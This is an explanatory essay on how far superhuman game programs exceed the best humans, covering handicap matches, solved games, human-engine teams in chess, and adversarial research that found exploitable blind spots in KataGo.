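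Professional players also got better after 2016, so the human level that programs are measured against rose too. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) graded more than 5.8 million moves by professionals, taken from the first 60 moves of games played between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo to estimate the player's chance of winning after each move and compared it with the chance after KataGo's preferred move.

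The quality of professional play barely changed from 1950 to 2016 and then rose sharply. New moves improved most, where a new move is the first in a game to create a sequence that no earlier game in the data contains. Before the programs arrived, new moves scored 0.61 points lower on the study's quality index than other moves. Afterwards new moves improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60, which nearly closed the gap. Players also started leaving known sequences earlier in the game.

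Shin and colleagues tested whether players had just memorised the programs' moves. Move quality still rose among the 60% of moves that differed from KataGo's first choice. It also rose between moves 21 and 50, although 99% of games had left all known sequences by move 21. Players also replied better after an opponent departed from KataGo's preferred line, where a memorised sequence would no longer help. Memorisation may explain part of the improvement, but players seem to have learned some general lessons too.

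One weakness is that KataGo did the grading. Players who adopted its preferences would score better even where those preferences were wrong. That bias is probably small, because KataGo is much stronger than any professional in most positions.

It is harder to say which programs taught people the most. The study treats AlphaGo's win in 2016 and the release of other superhuman programs in 2017 as one event, so it can't separate the effect of watching AlphaGo's games from the effect of practising with a program at home. Morse thinks KataGo was a better teacher than its predecessors because it estimates the score in points, as people do, while earlier programs gave only the chance of winning. He also says programs taught players to break off standard corner sequences early when another part of the board matters more, which fits the study's finding that new moves now come sooner.

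## How large is the lead when people are given a head start?

In slow games, the best Go program can give the top-ranked player a head start of about two stones and still have a fair chance of winning. The best chess engines can start without a knight and do about as well as strong grandmasters playing against them. In games of a few minutes, they can start without a rook and beat nearly all the world's top players.

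Games with a head start measure the lead over people better than the ratings that programs earn against each other, because the opponent is a real person. Even games give only a rough estimate of the lead, since people lose almost all of them. When the person gets extra stones in Go, or the program starts without a piece in chess, the scores are closer and a few dozen games give a good estimate. The result still depends on the time limit and on whether programmers prepared the program for such games.

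### Shin Jinseo against KataGo

In July 2026 Shin Jinseo played three games against KataGo in Seoul, with two black stones on the board before KataGo's first move. The Korea Baduk Association organised the series to mark ten years since Lee Sedol's match with AlphaGo, according to International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* (2026). KataGo played White and received half a point in compensation instead of the usual 7.5. Nate Morse, the Go teacher, told Lantz that this handicap amounts to one and a half extra moves, worth about 18 points of territory. Son, a Korean journalist, reported that Shin chose two stones because he thought he couldn't win an even game and would be the favourite with three.

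Shin also had five hours a game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move, or about 48 minutes in the longest game. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) says the organisers meant the extra time and the stones together to make the chances roughly equal.

| Date | Result for Shin | Moves | Points lost from his 18.5-point start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 July | Resigned when about 28.8 points behind | 245 | about 47 |
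| 19 July | Won by 4.5 points | 290 | 14 |
| 21 July | Won by 11.5 points | 221 | 7 |

In the first game, KataGo's second move was an unusual approach to a corner stone. Shin thought the move lost KataGo about a point, but it made a month of his preparation useless. On move 103 he tried to split two white groups, and the estimated winning chances swung to KataGo, which then captured five of his stones.

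In the second game he instead followed a memorised corner sequence of 53 moves, which settled a quarter of the board and left less room for complications. On move 102 he cut a large white group in two. The Korea JoongAng Daily quotes him as saying he would not have risked the cut if he had been short of time. In the third game he concentrated on territory and avoided fights, and his estimated winning chance never fell below 95%.

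The Korea Times (2026) reports that after the match Shin still could not say with confidence that he would beat KataGo consistently with two stones, and that he didn't think the result compared with Lee's single win on equal terms in 2016. Before the match, he had never beaten a similarly strong program in practice, even with two stones, according to International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win*.

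### What three games can show

Before the match, many experts said one win for Shin would be a success, and some analysts suggested he might need six stones. Six stones are worth five and a half extra moves, or roughly 70 points. If Shin had needed that much for an even game, he would have had almost no chance of winning two games with 18 points. The match is therefore good evidence against the six-stone forecast, at least when the human player has hours to think.

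The series is much weaker evidence on whether two stones is the right number. If Shin's chance of winning each game was p, his chance of winning at least two out of three was 3p² − 2p³. He would win the series one time in ten even with a 20% chance per game, and he would lose at least one game about a quarter of the time even with a 90% chance. His true chance per game could be anywhere from about one in seven to nearly certain.

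People did much worse in other games at two stones. Professionals often play the program FineArt online with this head start and one minute a move, and Morse says FineArt wins about 90% of the games. A player with a 10% chance of winning each game would win two out of three about 3% of the time, so Shin probably had better chances than that. Morse considers Shin the strongest player in the world by a wide margin, and Shin also had much more time.

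Morse also looked at the score of the third game, in which Shin lost only 7 points from his starting advantage, about the same as White's normal compensation. Despite this small loss, Morse doesn't believe Shin could have kept an even game close, and he is probably right. Shin could give up a few points on purpose to keep the game simple because he was ahead, and a player in an even game doesn't start with that lead.

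More games are likely. Morse has heard that the sponsors want a match every year against the top-ranked player, with stronger settings for KataGo. Human players may improve too. Park Jung-sang, a professional player and commentator, thought that without ten years of learning from AI, even three stones would have been difficult for the human player.

### Estimates in stones

Go players usually treat one handicap stone as one rank, worth about 14 points. Their estimates of the gaps between professionals, KataGo and perfect play are informal, and the methods differ a lot.

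| Gap | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Shin to KataGo (2026) | about 1½ stones | Three games with a two-stone head start |
| A Korean professional to KataGo (2020) | about 3 stones | A few games from her videos, with KataGo taking about 5 seconds a move |
| KataGo to perfect play (2020) | about 3.5 stones | Gains from longer search in games between copies of KataGo |
| KataGo to perfect play (2020) | about 3.8 stones | Spread of KataGo's errors |
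| KataGo to perfect play (2026) | less than 1 stone | Morse's study of games between top programs |

The 3.8-stone estimate comes from moha in the forum thread *Strength as error distribution*. It assumes that the standard deviation of a player's error per move is about equal to the average error. Over 150 moves, the average loss grows 150 times, but the standard deviation grows only about 12 times, the square root of 150. A player's average total loss per game should therefore be about 12 times its standard deviation from game to game.

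Changing White's compensation by 2 points moved KataGo's estimated winning chance by about 12.5 percentage points, which implies a spread of about 4.4 points. Multiplying by 12 gives a distance from perfect play of about 53 points, or 3.8 stones. The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but a player who misjudges one kind of position will misjudge it repeatedly. moha warned against taking the result too seriously and noted that it applies to KataGo with short searches. A program that searches longer would be closer to perfect.

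Morse bases his much lower figure on how little the score changes when KataGo plays itself or another top program. Mistakes in those games are often worth a tenth of a point, and he would be surprised if a perfect player gained more than 7 or 8 points over a whole game. But much of the evidence that the mistakes are small comes from KataGo's own scoring, which can't reveal errors KataGo doesn't recognise. KataGo has also improved since 2020, which may partly explain why his figure is lower than the older estimates.

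A lead of two stones is consistent with the rating gains of 1,000 points or more in the previous section, because a stone is worth more rating points at higher levels. In *"Indefinite improvement" for AlphaZero-like engines*, gennan puts one rank at about 50 Elo points among casual players, 100 among strong amateurs and 200 near the top of the amateur scale. For KataGo, gennan used its estimate that Black wins 44% of games from an empty board but only 6.2% after passing on the first move. That drop in the odds equals about 430 Elo points for one stone.

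By gennan's rough conversion, AlphaGo Zero's lead of more than 1,400 points over AlphaGo Lee equals a handicap of about two stones. David Wu objected that the conversion put KataGo near the level of AlphaGo Lee, when KataGo was probably close to the much stronger AlphaGo Master.

gennan also argued that a single point of territory can be worth at most 400 Elo points, even near perfect play. A player who loses one point in every second game would draw half the games against a perfect opponent and lose the rest. That is a 25% score, or about 200 Elo points behind, for an average loss of half a point. Wu replied that the same reasoning would limit the whole range of chess ratings to 800 points, because a chess result can change only from a loss to a draw to a win. The actual range is far wider, since players can build up small advantages before the result changes. The last few points before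 perfect Go could therefore be worth many more rating points than gennan's limit allows.

### Chess without a knight, a rook or a queen

Leela Chess Zero's developers and volunteers run versions of the engine that start the game without a piece. The table lists the main results, with the human player's time given in minutes plus seconds added per move. Leela usually answered in a second or two.

| Opponent | Date | Leela gave up | Time | Leela's score |
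|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Navara | March 2024 | Knight | Six of ten games at 3+2 | 3–7 |
| Aleksandr Lenderman | Autumn 2024 | Knight | 15+10 | 15–3 |
| Awonder Liang | December 2024 | Knight | Ten of 14 games at 3+2 | 9.5–4.5 |
| Joel Benjamin | January 2025 | Knight | 60+30 | 3.5–4.5 |
| Fabiano Caruana | January 2025 | Knight | 3+2 | 8.5–0.5 |
| Hikaru Nakamura | 2025 | Knight | Blitz | 14–2 |
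| Hikaru Nakamura | Mid-2025 | Rook | 3+2 | 9.5–4.5 |
| 17 players in Jerusalem, average rating 2166 | November 2025 | Rook | 90+30 | 22–9 |
| Jeffery Xiong | Early 2026 | Queen for a knight | 3+1 | 14–20 |

*Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025) reports the Navara and Liang results, and the forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025) reports Benjamin's and Caruana's. Caruana was ranked second in the world at the time. Nakamura also drew a match of one-minute games against Leela playing without its queen, according to Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025).

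The human player's thinking time affects the lead more than almost anything else. In Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), Kaufman, who helps run the project, compared fast and slow games that Leela started without a rook. Leela played at a 2909 level in 59 blitz games against grandmasters from the world's top 50, and at a 2321 level in the slow games in Jerusalem. Standard estimates put the difference in quality between blitz and slow chess at about 500 points, so the gap of almost 600 suggests that a head start helps people a little more when they have time to think.

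The Jerusalem games were a stricter test than most online play. The players sat together at a chess club, which ruled out cheating, and played for prize money. Nobody won with less than 97% accuracy, as measured by Stockfish. However, 12 of the 17 players were aged 12 to 23, and young players are often stronger than their ratings.

From these results, Kaufman estimates that in slow chess a player rated about 2400 would be evenly matched with an engine that starts without a rook, and a player rated about 2600 with one that starts without a knight. A player rated 2800 would score about 76% against a 2600 opponent, so the strongest grandmasters should need a head start smaller than a knight. The 2600 figure rests on little evidence. Leela's score against Benjamin, who was rated 2473, corresponds to only about 2430, and Leela played only two more games without a knight in Jerusalem. It won both,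 one against an international master. Leela also searched for longer after the first day of the Benjamin match.

In blitz, the fair head start for the best players is somewhere between a rook and queen-for-knight odds, where the engine gives up its queen and the player gives up a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a $300 prize for the first titled player to win a 30-game series against Leela at queen-for-knight odds. Several grandmasters failed, but Xiong, whose blitz rating is over 2700, won 20–14 after losing on his first day. Kaufman thinks Leela's results would fall noticeably with each minute added to the clock.

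### Training for a head start

An engine built for equal games is not the best at giving a head start. Its search assumes that the opponent will find the best replies, so it rejects traps that a person might fall into. It also has no reason to avoid trading pieces, although trades help the side with more material. Kaufman's example is that it is better to be behind 9 to 8 in material than 5 to 4.

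For Navara's match, Leela used an ordinary network with a setting called contempt, which makes the engine assume a weaker opponent. Volunteers then trained networks for playing without a knight. In the training games, the older version played against an engine that imitated strong human play (Marcogio9, 2024, *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games*). Navara scored 75% in his 3+2 games, while Liang, who had almost the same rating, scored 20% against the new network nine months later. The samples are small, but the lead over people seemed to grow a lot with the same head start.

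The search can also be adapted. Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, changed how Leela predicts the opponent's moves. After a set number of visits to a position where the opponent is to move, the search stops updating its view of the replies and keeps sampling them in the same proportions. The imagined opponent therefore goes on making the mistakes of a shallow search, while Leela looks deeper on its own turns. Joshi tested both methods without a queen against a fixed opponent:

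| Positions searched per move | Ordinary search | Adapted search |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

The ordinary search got worse at this task as it looked further ahead, beyond about 800 positions. The adapted version gained about 150 rating points against people online.

With its best settings, KataGo could probably give Shin somewhat more than two stones. It has a mode for giving head starts, which it learned from games where one side could search more than the other. Morse says the organisers apparently left this mode off in the match with Shin, along with the option to think during Shin's turns. He believes KataGo might have won the second game with the mode on. Wu wrote in 2020 that such training could swing results between two programs by 400 to 700 Elo points with three stones, while barely changing their strength in even games. gennan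 estimated that this swing is worth about half a stone.

A program can also increase its lead over people by specialising in giving head starts, without getting better at chess or Go. A program that knew only the true result of every position would be bad at giving head starts, because every move from a lost position would look equally bad.

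## How much room was there above the best humans in games that were solved?

The gap between the best humans and perfect play was small in draughts, modest in two-player limit poker and large in Othello. Researchers can check results against perfect play in solved games, but they can only estimate the gap in chess and full-size Go.

### What solving a game means

Solving a game means working out its result when neither side makes a mistake. The computer scientist Victor Allis defined three levels of solution in 1994, and later researchers added two more.

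| Level | What researchers know | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ultra-weak | The result of perfect play, but no strategy that achieves it | Hex on large boards (the first player wins) |
| Weak | The result, and a strategy that achieves it from the starting position | Draughts |
| Essentially weak | A strategy so close to perfect that a lifetime of games couldn't reveal the difference | Two-player limit poker |
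| Semi-strong | Perfect play in every position that can arise while at least one side plays perfectly | Othello on a 6 by 6 board |
| Strong | Perfect play in every position | Awari, an African board game |

A weak solution takes much less computation than a strong one because it can ignore most positions. To prove that a program never loses, researchers must check every move the opponent could make, but only one good reply to each. Takizawa (2024), in *Semi-Strongly Solved*, found that even a semi-strong solution of Connect Four covers about 9,000 times fewer positions than a strong one.

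If the opponent blunders, a program with a weak solution still can't lose, but it may fail to win. The proof also skips many positions that people reach in real games, so grading all of a champion's moves would take extra computation.

### Draughts

In 1989 Jonathan Schaeffer and his team at the University of Alberta began work on Chinook, a program for draughts (checkers in North America). In 1992 it played for the world title against Marion Tinsley, who had dominated the game since 1950. Tinsley won four games, lost two and drew 33. He withdrew from the 1994 rematch because of illness and died eight months later. By 1996 Chinook was much stronger than any living player, according to *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007).

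Tinsley almost never lost to people. Schaeffer and colleagues count three losses between 1950 and 1991. ChessBase's *500 billion billion moves later, computers solve checkers* reports seven losses in 45 years, which include the 1992 match, out of many tens of thousands of games. Even if he played only 20,000 games, that would be one loss in about 2,900.

This record makes him look closer to perfect than he was, because a mistake loses a game only if the opponent can exploit it. Against Chinook he lost two games, or one in 20, more than a hundred times as often as in this record. A player who lost one game in 20 to a perfect opponent and drew the rest would be only about 18 Elo points behind. Because two losses are a small sample, his true rate could have been as high as one in six, which would put him about 60 points behind. Chinook was not perfect in 1992 either, and probably missed some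 of his mistakes. Still, he was probably less than 100 points below perfect play, while today's chess engines lead the world champion by very roughly 800.

Schaeffer's team finished proving in 2007 that draughts is a draw if both sides play perfectly. Their computers worked backwards from the end of the game, calculating the result of every position with one piece, then two, and so on up to ten, about 39 trillion positions. Another program worked forward from the opening. It kept a list of positions whose results were still needed for the proof and sent each one to solvers, which searched ahead until they reached positions with ten pieces or fewer, whose results were already known. Draughts suits this method because players must capture when they can, so pieces leave the board quickly.

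The search from the opening covered about 10¹⁴ positions, a tiny fraction of the 5 × 10²⁰ in the game. Tournament games start with three randomly chosen moves, which gives roughly 300 openings, but the team had to solve only 19 of them. The others were duplicates or could be skipped under alpha-beta search because they could not change the result.

The proof also let the researchers check what people knew about draughts. Grandmasters had believed for decades that the game was a draw, and the team began its search with a line considered best in the human literature. The researchers compared the proof's main lines with published human analysis and found only unimportant errors in the analysis, which fits the small gap in Tinsley's results. Experts did get some positions wrong. According to Discover's *The Next Jump in Artificial Intelligence*, masters believed for 97 years that White always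 won a certain position, until Chinook refuted this in less than a second.

### Othello

In Othello, players place discs on an 8 by 8 board and flip any opposing discs caught in a line between two of their own. The player with more discs at the end wins. In 1997 the program Logistello beat the world champion, Takeshi Murakami, by six games to none. A player who lost fewer than 60% of games to Logistello would have less than a 5% chance of losing six in a row.

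*Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) claims to weakly solve the game, finding that perfect play by both sides ends in a draw. If that is right, Murakami made at least one losing mistake in every game, because a player can't lose from a drawn position without one.

Takizawa's computation had three main steps:

1. The program listed all 2,958,551 positions that can arise after ten moves, treating mirror images as one, and had an existing Othello engine called Edax estimate the result of each.
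2. It chose 2,587 of these positions that would together prove a draw if the predictions were correct.
3. To check the predictions, it looked 14 moves further ahead and had Edax search the positions it needed there, about 1.5 billion, to the end of the game. When a result contradicted a prediction, the program worked out which extra positions it needed and repeated the step.

The whole computation searched about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ positions.

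The claim is credible but less secure than the proof for draughts, parts of which others had verified independently. Yamana, a student at the University of Tsukuba, noted in the Japanese explainer *「オセロが解けた」を白黒ハッキリさせようじゃないか* (2024) that nobody had yet refereed or replicated it. In the forum thread *Othello is solved (weakly)* (2023), John Kominek worried that Takizawa's changes to Edax had left in a shortcut that could miss good moves. Richard Delorme, who wrote Edax, read the modified code and approved it, explaining that the changes affect only speed and that Edax turns off its risky shortcuts when solving a position. Takizawa published the code and the raw results, so others can repeat any part of the work. An error that changed the result would be surprising, since expert players already expected a draw.

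### Go on small boards

A program weakly solved Go on the 5 by 5 board in 2002. The 7 by 7 board has no rigorous solution, but strong players have analysed it for decades. The consensus was that Black wins by 9 points with perfect play.

In 2020 KataGo helped people find a cut for White on move 12 that most of this analysis had missed. KataGo's *7x7 Highlights and Discoveries* (2021) concludes that Black's margin is probably 8 points under Japanese rules, which count surrounded territory and captured stones. The margin is still 9 under Chinese rules, which count surrounded territory and stones on the board. Scores under Chinese rules usually change two points at a time, so they don't reflect the one-point improvement. A 2011 paper had already included the key moves but didn't draw this conclusion. KataGo's developers say they can't be sure the new result is optimal.

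If it is, decades of human analysis came within a point of perfect play. A professional in a timed game would do worse, so this measures what people can work out together rather than how well one person plays.

### Limit poker for two players

Perfect play means something different in poker because players can't see each other's cards. A player who always bets strong hands and folds weak ones is easy to read, so a good strategy must randomize its choices and sometimes bluff. A perfect strategy is one that no opponent can beat on average when the players take equal turns as dealer.

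Exploitability is the usual measure of how far a strategy is from perfect. It is the average amount per hand that the strategy would lose to an opponent who knew it completely and played the best possible reply. Researchers measure it in thousandths of a big blind, the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand. A perfect strategy has an exploitability of zero. A player who folded every hand would lose half a big blind as dealer and a whole one otherwise, an average of 750 thousandths per hand.

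In 2015 a team at the University of Alberta announced a near-perfect strategy for two-player limit Texas hold'em, in which the rules fix the size of bets and the number of raises (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved*). The strategy, called Cepheus, has an exploitability of 0.986 thousandths. The team chose 1 thousandth as its threshold by imagining someone who plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years. That comes to about 61 million hands. Luck moves the result of a single hand by about 5 big blinds, so the smallest loss that this person could reliably detect is

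1.64 × 5 / √61,320,000 ≈ 0.00105 big blinds

or about 1 thousandth.

Cepheus was trained by a form of self-play. At each decision, the program records its regret for each option, meaning how much better it would have done by choosing that option in earlier rounds. It then picks options in proportion to their regret. The new version never lets regret fall below zero, so an option that looked bad for a long time can be chosen again as soon as it proves useful. The computation took 68.5 days on 200 machines with 24 cores each.

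*Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017), an extended version, reports how earlier programs did against Cepheus. All figures are in thousandths of a big blind per hand.

| Program | Exploitability | Average loss to Cepheus |
|---|---|---|
| Polaris (2007) | 276 | 26 |
| Polaris (2008) | 235 | 22 |
| Hyperborean (2009) | 441 | 19 |
| Hyperborean (2011) | 106 | 8 |
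| Cepheus (2014) | 0.986 | – |

Polaris allows a comparison with human players because it narrowly lost a match against professionals in 2007 and narrowly beat them in 2008. If the professionals were about as strong as Polaris, Cepheus would win roughly 20 to 25 thousandths of a big blind per hand from them. Professionals commonly aim to win 50 thousandths from weaker opponents, so the gap between the best humans and perfect play was smaller than the gap between the best humans and weaker players.

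That estimate is rough. Even a match of 100,000 hands leaves an error of about 31 thousandths either way, which is larger than the gap. Cepheus also doesn't adapt to its opponent's mistakes, so a strategy designed to exploit a particular professional could win much more. A program's losses to Cepheus can differ widely from its exploitability. The 2009 version of Hyperborean lost less to Cepheus than earlier programs did, but its exploitability was much higher.

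Ordinary players did far worse. Visitors to the team's website played 3.6 million hands against Cepheus. To avoid mistaking luck for skill, the researchers ranked the 821 accounts with at least 500 hands by their results on half of their hands, then measured their losses on the other half. The best fifth still lost 87 thousandths a hand.

Strong players generally think the dealer should open with a raise instead of just matching the big blind, and Cepheus almost always does so. But it plays more hands than most people do when the dealer raises first, and it rarely makes the last permitted raise in the first round, which some strong players do often.

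### Backgammon

Nobody has solved backgammon, but players measure their mistakes on a common scale. A program estimates how many points each possible move would win on average, often by playing the position out thousands of times with random dice. The size of a mistake is the difference between the estimates for the best move and the move played. The popular performance rating is the average loss per decision multiplied by 500, so lower is better. The strongest players average about 3 over long matches, a loss of roughly 0.006 points per decision, or about 0.15 points in a game with 25 real decisions.

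Leading programs score much closer to zero than people do, but programs also set the scale, so it has the same bias as grading chess moves with an engine. The gap is real, but its exact size is uncertain, and the scale can't show how far the programs are from perfect play. Hypergammon, a version of backgammon with three pieces a side, is an exception. Hugh Sconyers, who invented it in 1993, strongly solved it, so a computer could grade every move exactly.

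### Why the headroom differed

Go gives the clearest evidence that a game's complexity affects how much room there is above the best humans, because it can be played with the same rules on boards of different sizes. On a 7 by 7 board, human analysis was at most about a point from the probable best result. On a 19 by 19 board, KataGo can give the top-ranked player a head start worth about 18 points and still have a chance of winning.

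Othello has more positions (about 10²⁸) than draughts, but draws probably matter as much as size. As in chess, a draughts player can make small errors and still hold a draw. Othello is drawn only if the discs split equally, so a one-disc advantage wins and small errors lose games.

Luck makes the gap between a program and the best humans look smaller in match results. If Cepheus won 22 thousandths of a big blind per hand from a professional, it would finish ahead in about 56% of 1,000-hand matches, equivalent to a lead of about 40 Elo points. With the same difference in skill, it would finish ahead in 67% of 10,000-hand matches, equivalent to about 120 points. A rating gap in a game of chance therefore means little unless the length of the match is given.

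Programs passed the champions of draughts and Othello within a few years of each other in the 1990s, but the draughts champion, Tinsley, had very little room left above him, while the Othello champion, Murakami, had a lot. Solved games are a biased sample because researchers can solve only the simpler ones. Harder games, such as chess and full-size Go, probably have more room above the best humans than most solved games do.

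## Where did people keep an edge over superhuman programs?

After programs passed the best humans, people could still help a chess engine play better, and they could still beat Go programs by exploiting blind spots. Players in correspondence chess, where they have days for each move, stopped winning games by helping their engines about 15 years after engines became favourites against any human. Go programs still had these blind spots in 2024, when researchers trained a program that won more than half its games against a recent version of KataGo.

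### Teams of people and engines

Kasparov proposed games in which each player could consult a computer, and tried this against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in 1998. He had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess a month earlier, but the match with computers ended 3–3. Kasparov (2010) explained in *The Chess Master and the Computer* that the machine had cancelled his advantage in calculating tactics.

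In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament, which allowed any kind of help. Two entries ran Hydra, a chess machine with special-purpose chips, and both went out before the quarter-finals, according to ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005). The winners were Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two amateurs from New Hampshire who used three ordinary PCs. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) gives their United States ratings as 1685 and 1398. If neither player had help, a grandmaster rated 2500 would expect to score about 99% against the stronger of the two.

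Kasparov concluded that how players worked with their chess engines mattered more than how strong the players or the engines were. Weak players with a good method for using engines had beaten both strong engines playing alone and grandmasters who used their engines less well.

The winners described their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They usually picked up to three candidate moves, divided the analysis between them and compared the evaluations of two engines whose tendencies they knew. In the decisive game of the final, they rejected a pawn move that almost every engine preferred and played a queen move that led their opponent to misplace his queen.

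That account fits Kasparov's explanation, but opening preparation helped too. Stephen had tested the opening in hundreds of games between engines, and he had found their 16th move in a recent correspondence game. The final, with one win and three draws, was too close to show that their method was better than the grandmaster's.

Two years later the advantage was harder to see. *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007) reports on a qualifying event with 112 entries, about half of them engines playing on their own. Five of the ten qualifiers were also engines on their own, so having a human partner made no obvious difference to the chance of qualifying. The engine Rybka, running on 32 processors without human help, came first. No grandmaster qualified, and the account that had won in 2005 finished 54th. The comparison is rough because hardware varied a lot between entries.

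Teams of people and engines still won the freestyle finals. No engine playing alone had won one before 2007, and in the June 2007 final the 32-processor machine came sixth of ten. Nickel (2007) reported in *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* that the winners were Vasik Rajlich, who wrote Rybka, and his wife Iweta, an international master. Before the final, Nickel had expected the machine to struggle because its opponents could now prepare for it.

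### Correspondence chess

These freestyle games gave each side an hour plus 15 seconds a move. Nickel wrote that many players wanted slower games, mainly because a human partner might then have more to contribute. Correspondence chess is much slower, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) lets players use engines. Its results page, *World Championship 29 Final*, lists a time limit of 50 days for every ten moves.

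If some people still helped their engines more than others did, those people should win games. The table shows how often games in the world championship finals ended in draws. The figures up to the 32nd final come from the American correspondence league CCLA, and the last two rows come from the federation's official reports.

| Finals | Years they started | Finished games | Share drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
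| 1st to 15th | 1950–1996 | 1,621 | 39% |
| 16th to 21st | 1999–2005 | 665 | 62% |
| 22nd to 25th | 2007–2009 | 528 | 68% |
| 26th to 28th | 2010–2013 | 408 | 85% |
| 29th to 32nd | 2015–2020 | 544 | 90% |
| 33rd | 2022 | 126 | 100% |
| 34th (still running) | 2024 | about 57 | 100% |

All ten wins in the 33rd final were forfeits after the death of Aleksandr Dronov, a former champion. The ten players who received those points shared the title, an outcome Tani (2025) called perhaps paradoxical in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*. In the following year's report, Tani (2026) counted 54% of the games in the 34th final as finished, all of them draws.

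Even the wins in the 32nd final are weak evidence of human skill. According to *32nd ICCF WC statistics*, a forum post, 17 of its 136 games had a winner, but one player lost 13 of those, leaving only four decisive games among the other sixteen players. Jon Edwards took the title with two wins, and he says a clerical error gave him one of them.

*Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023) describes how people used to win. In one game, a book and the engines of the time recommended a line that won a pawn, but the ending was a draw because the defender could set up a blockade that the engines didn't understand. Edwards chose a different ending, too far ahead for the engines to judge, and won. In 2017 he beat the reigning Russian champion with a bishop move that seemed to lose a piece until the search went several moves deeper.

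In the 2020 final he tried a slow plan to force a series of pawn moves and then attack. He forced some of them, but the next would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or pawn move, which would have let his opponent claim a draw. He gave up the plan, and the game was drawn.

The draw rate had been climbing for two decades. It was already 93% in the final that started in 2017, three years before Stockfish adopted a neural network. Neural-network engines, which Edwards blames for a sudden change, may have removed only the last few wins.

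### How long human help mattered

People often say that human help stayed useful for 15 to 20 years after programs passed the best humans. That is about right, at the low end, for correspondence chess, the slowest form of the game, if programs passed humans in 2006, the date that ratings and match results support. Human help stopped being useful there sometime between June 2020, when the last final with a few real wins began, and November 2022, when the first final without any began. That is 14 to 16 years after 2006, or 23 to 25 years after Deep Blue's win in 1997.

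Teams of people and engines probably kept their edge for less time in faster games. Engines playing alone already did as well as teams in the 2007 qualifying event, but a team still won that year's final, so these events don't show when the edge ended.

The correspondence results also don't show whether a person still adds anything to an engine, because every competitor in them is a person using one. They show only that one person's help no longer beats another's. A better test would be to match an engine alone against the same engine with a human partner, although draws could still hide a small benefit.

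### Programs trained to beat KataGo

The other human edge came from looking for positions that a superhuman program misplays. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained programs solely to beat KataGo.

The researchers' attacker started with a random network and played against a frozen copy of KataGo, learning only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could run that network on any position but couldn't see its weights. They trained the attacker first against early, weak versions of KataGo, then against stronger versions with more search.

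The first attacker won by tricking KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. This worked only when KataGo searched very little or not at all. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing early and trained a new attacker.

The new attacker got KataGo to build a large group of stones in a ring, then captured the whole group. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo searching 4,096 positions a move. KataGo needs far less search than that to beat the best humans. KataGo typically estimated its winning chance at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture. Yet the attacker was a poor Go player that lost to amateurs.

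People could copy the attack. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo program online in more than 90% of games, without computer help. He also won after giving the program a nine-stone handicap. Shin Jinseo, who used no such exploit in his 2026 match against KataGo, received a two-stone handicap to make the match competitive. Other players have since used the ring attack against several Go programs, including Tencent's FineArt.

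### Why ratings miss blind spots

A rating measures a program's average strength against its usual opponents. Suppose one opponent in a hundred knows an exploit and always wins, while the program beats everyone else. The program still scores 99%, which the Elo formula converts to a lead of about 800 points over the field. An attacker looks for that one opponent, and so tests the program's worst-case strength, which is its result against its most difficult opponent.

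Wang and colleagues' attacker scored 97.3% against KataGo, which by the Elo formula puts it about 620 points higher. But KataGo is far stronger than any amateur, and amateurs beat the attacker, so a single Elo rating can't describe the attacker's results against both.

Limit poker programs show the same gap between their losses to Cepheus and their exploitability, which is the exact amount they would lose to the strongest possible opponent. Go has too many positions for anyone to calculate exploitability, so a successful attack shows only that a program's worst case is at least as bad as its result against that attacker.

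In theory, an idealised form of self-play ends in a strategy that nobody can exploit, but real training falls short of that. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, suspect that a program trained only against itself has little incentive to explore unusual positions. For example, it would not learn to defend a ring of stones if its opponent could not attack one.

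### Search, patches and a new network

More search makes KataGo harder to exploit. The attacker's win rate fell from 97% to 82% when KataGo searched a million positions a move, and to 72% at ten million. The 82% and 72% figures come from only 50 games each. Searching ten million positions takes over an hour a move on a fast home computer.

Training against the attack also helps somewhat. From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small share of its training games, 0.08% at first, from ring positions. The original attacker soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the patched network, and it began winning again with a slightly different ring.

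Tseng and colleagues studied later versions of KataGo and tried two defences of their own. In one, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. In the other, they built a new Go program around a transformer. KataGo's developer had suggested that KataGo's older type of network judges whether a group is safe by combining local information, which might fail around a large ring. A transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly.

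| Program attacked | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | 100,000 | 18% |
| KataGo, December 2023, with more of that training | 4,096 | 65% |
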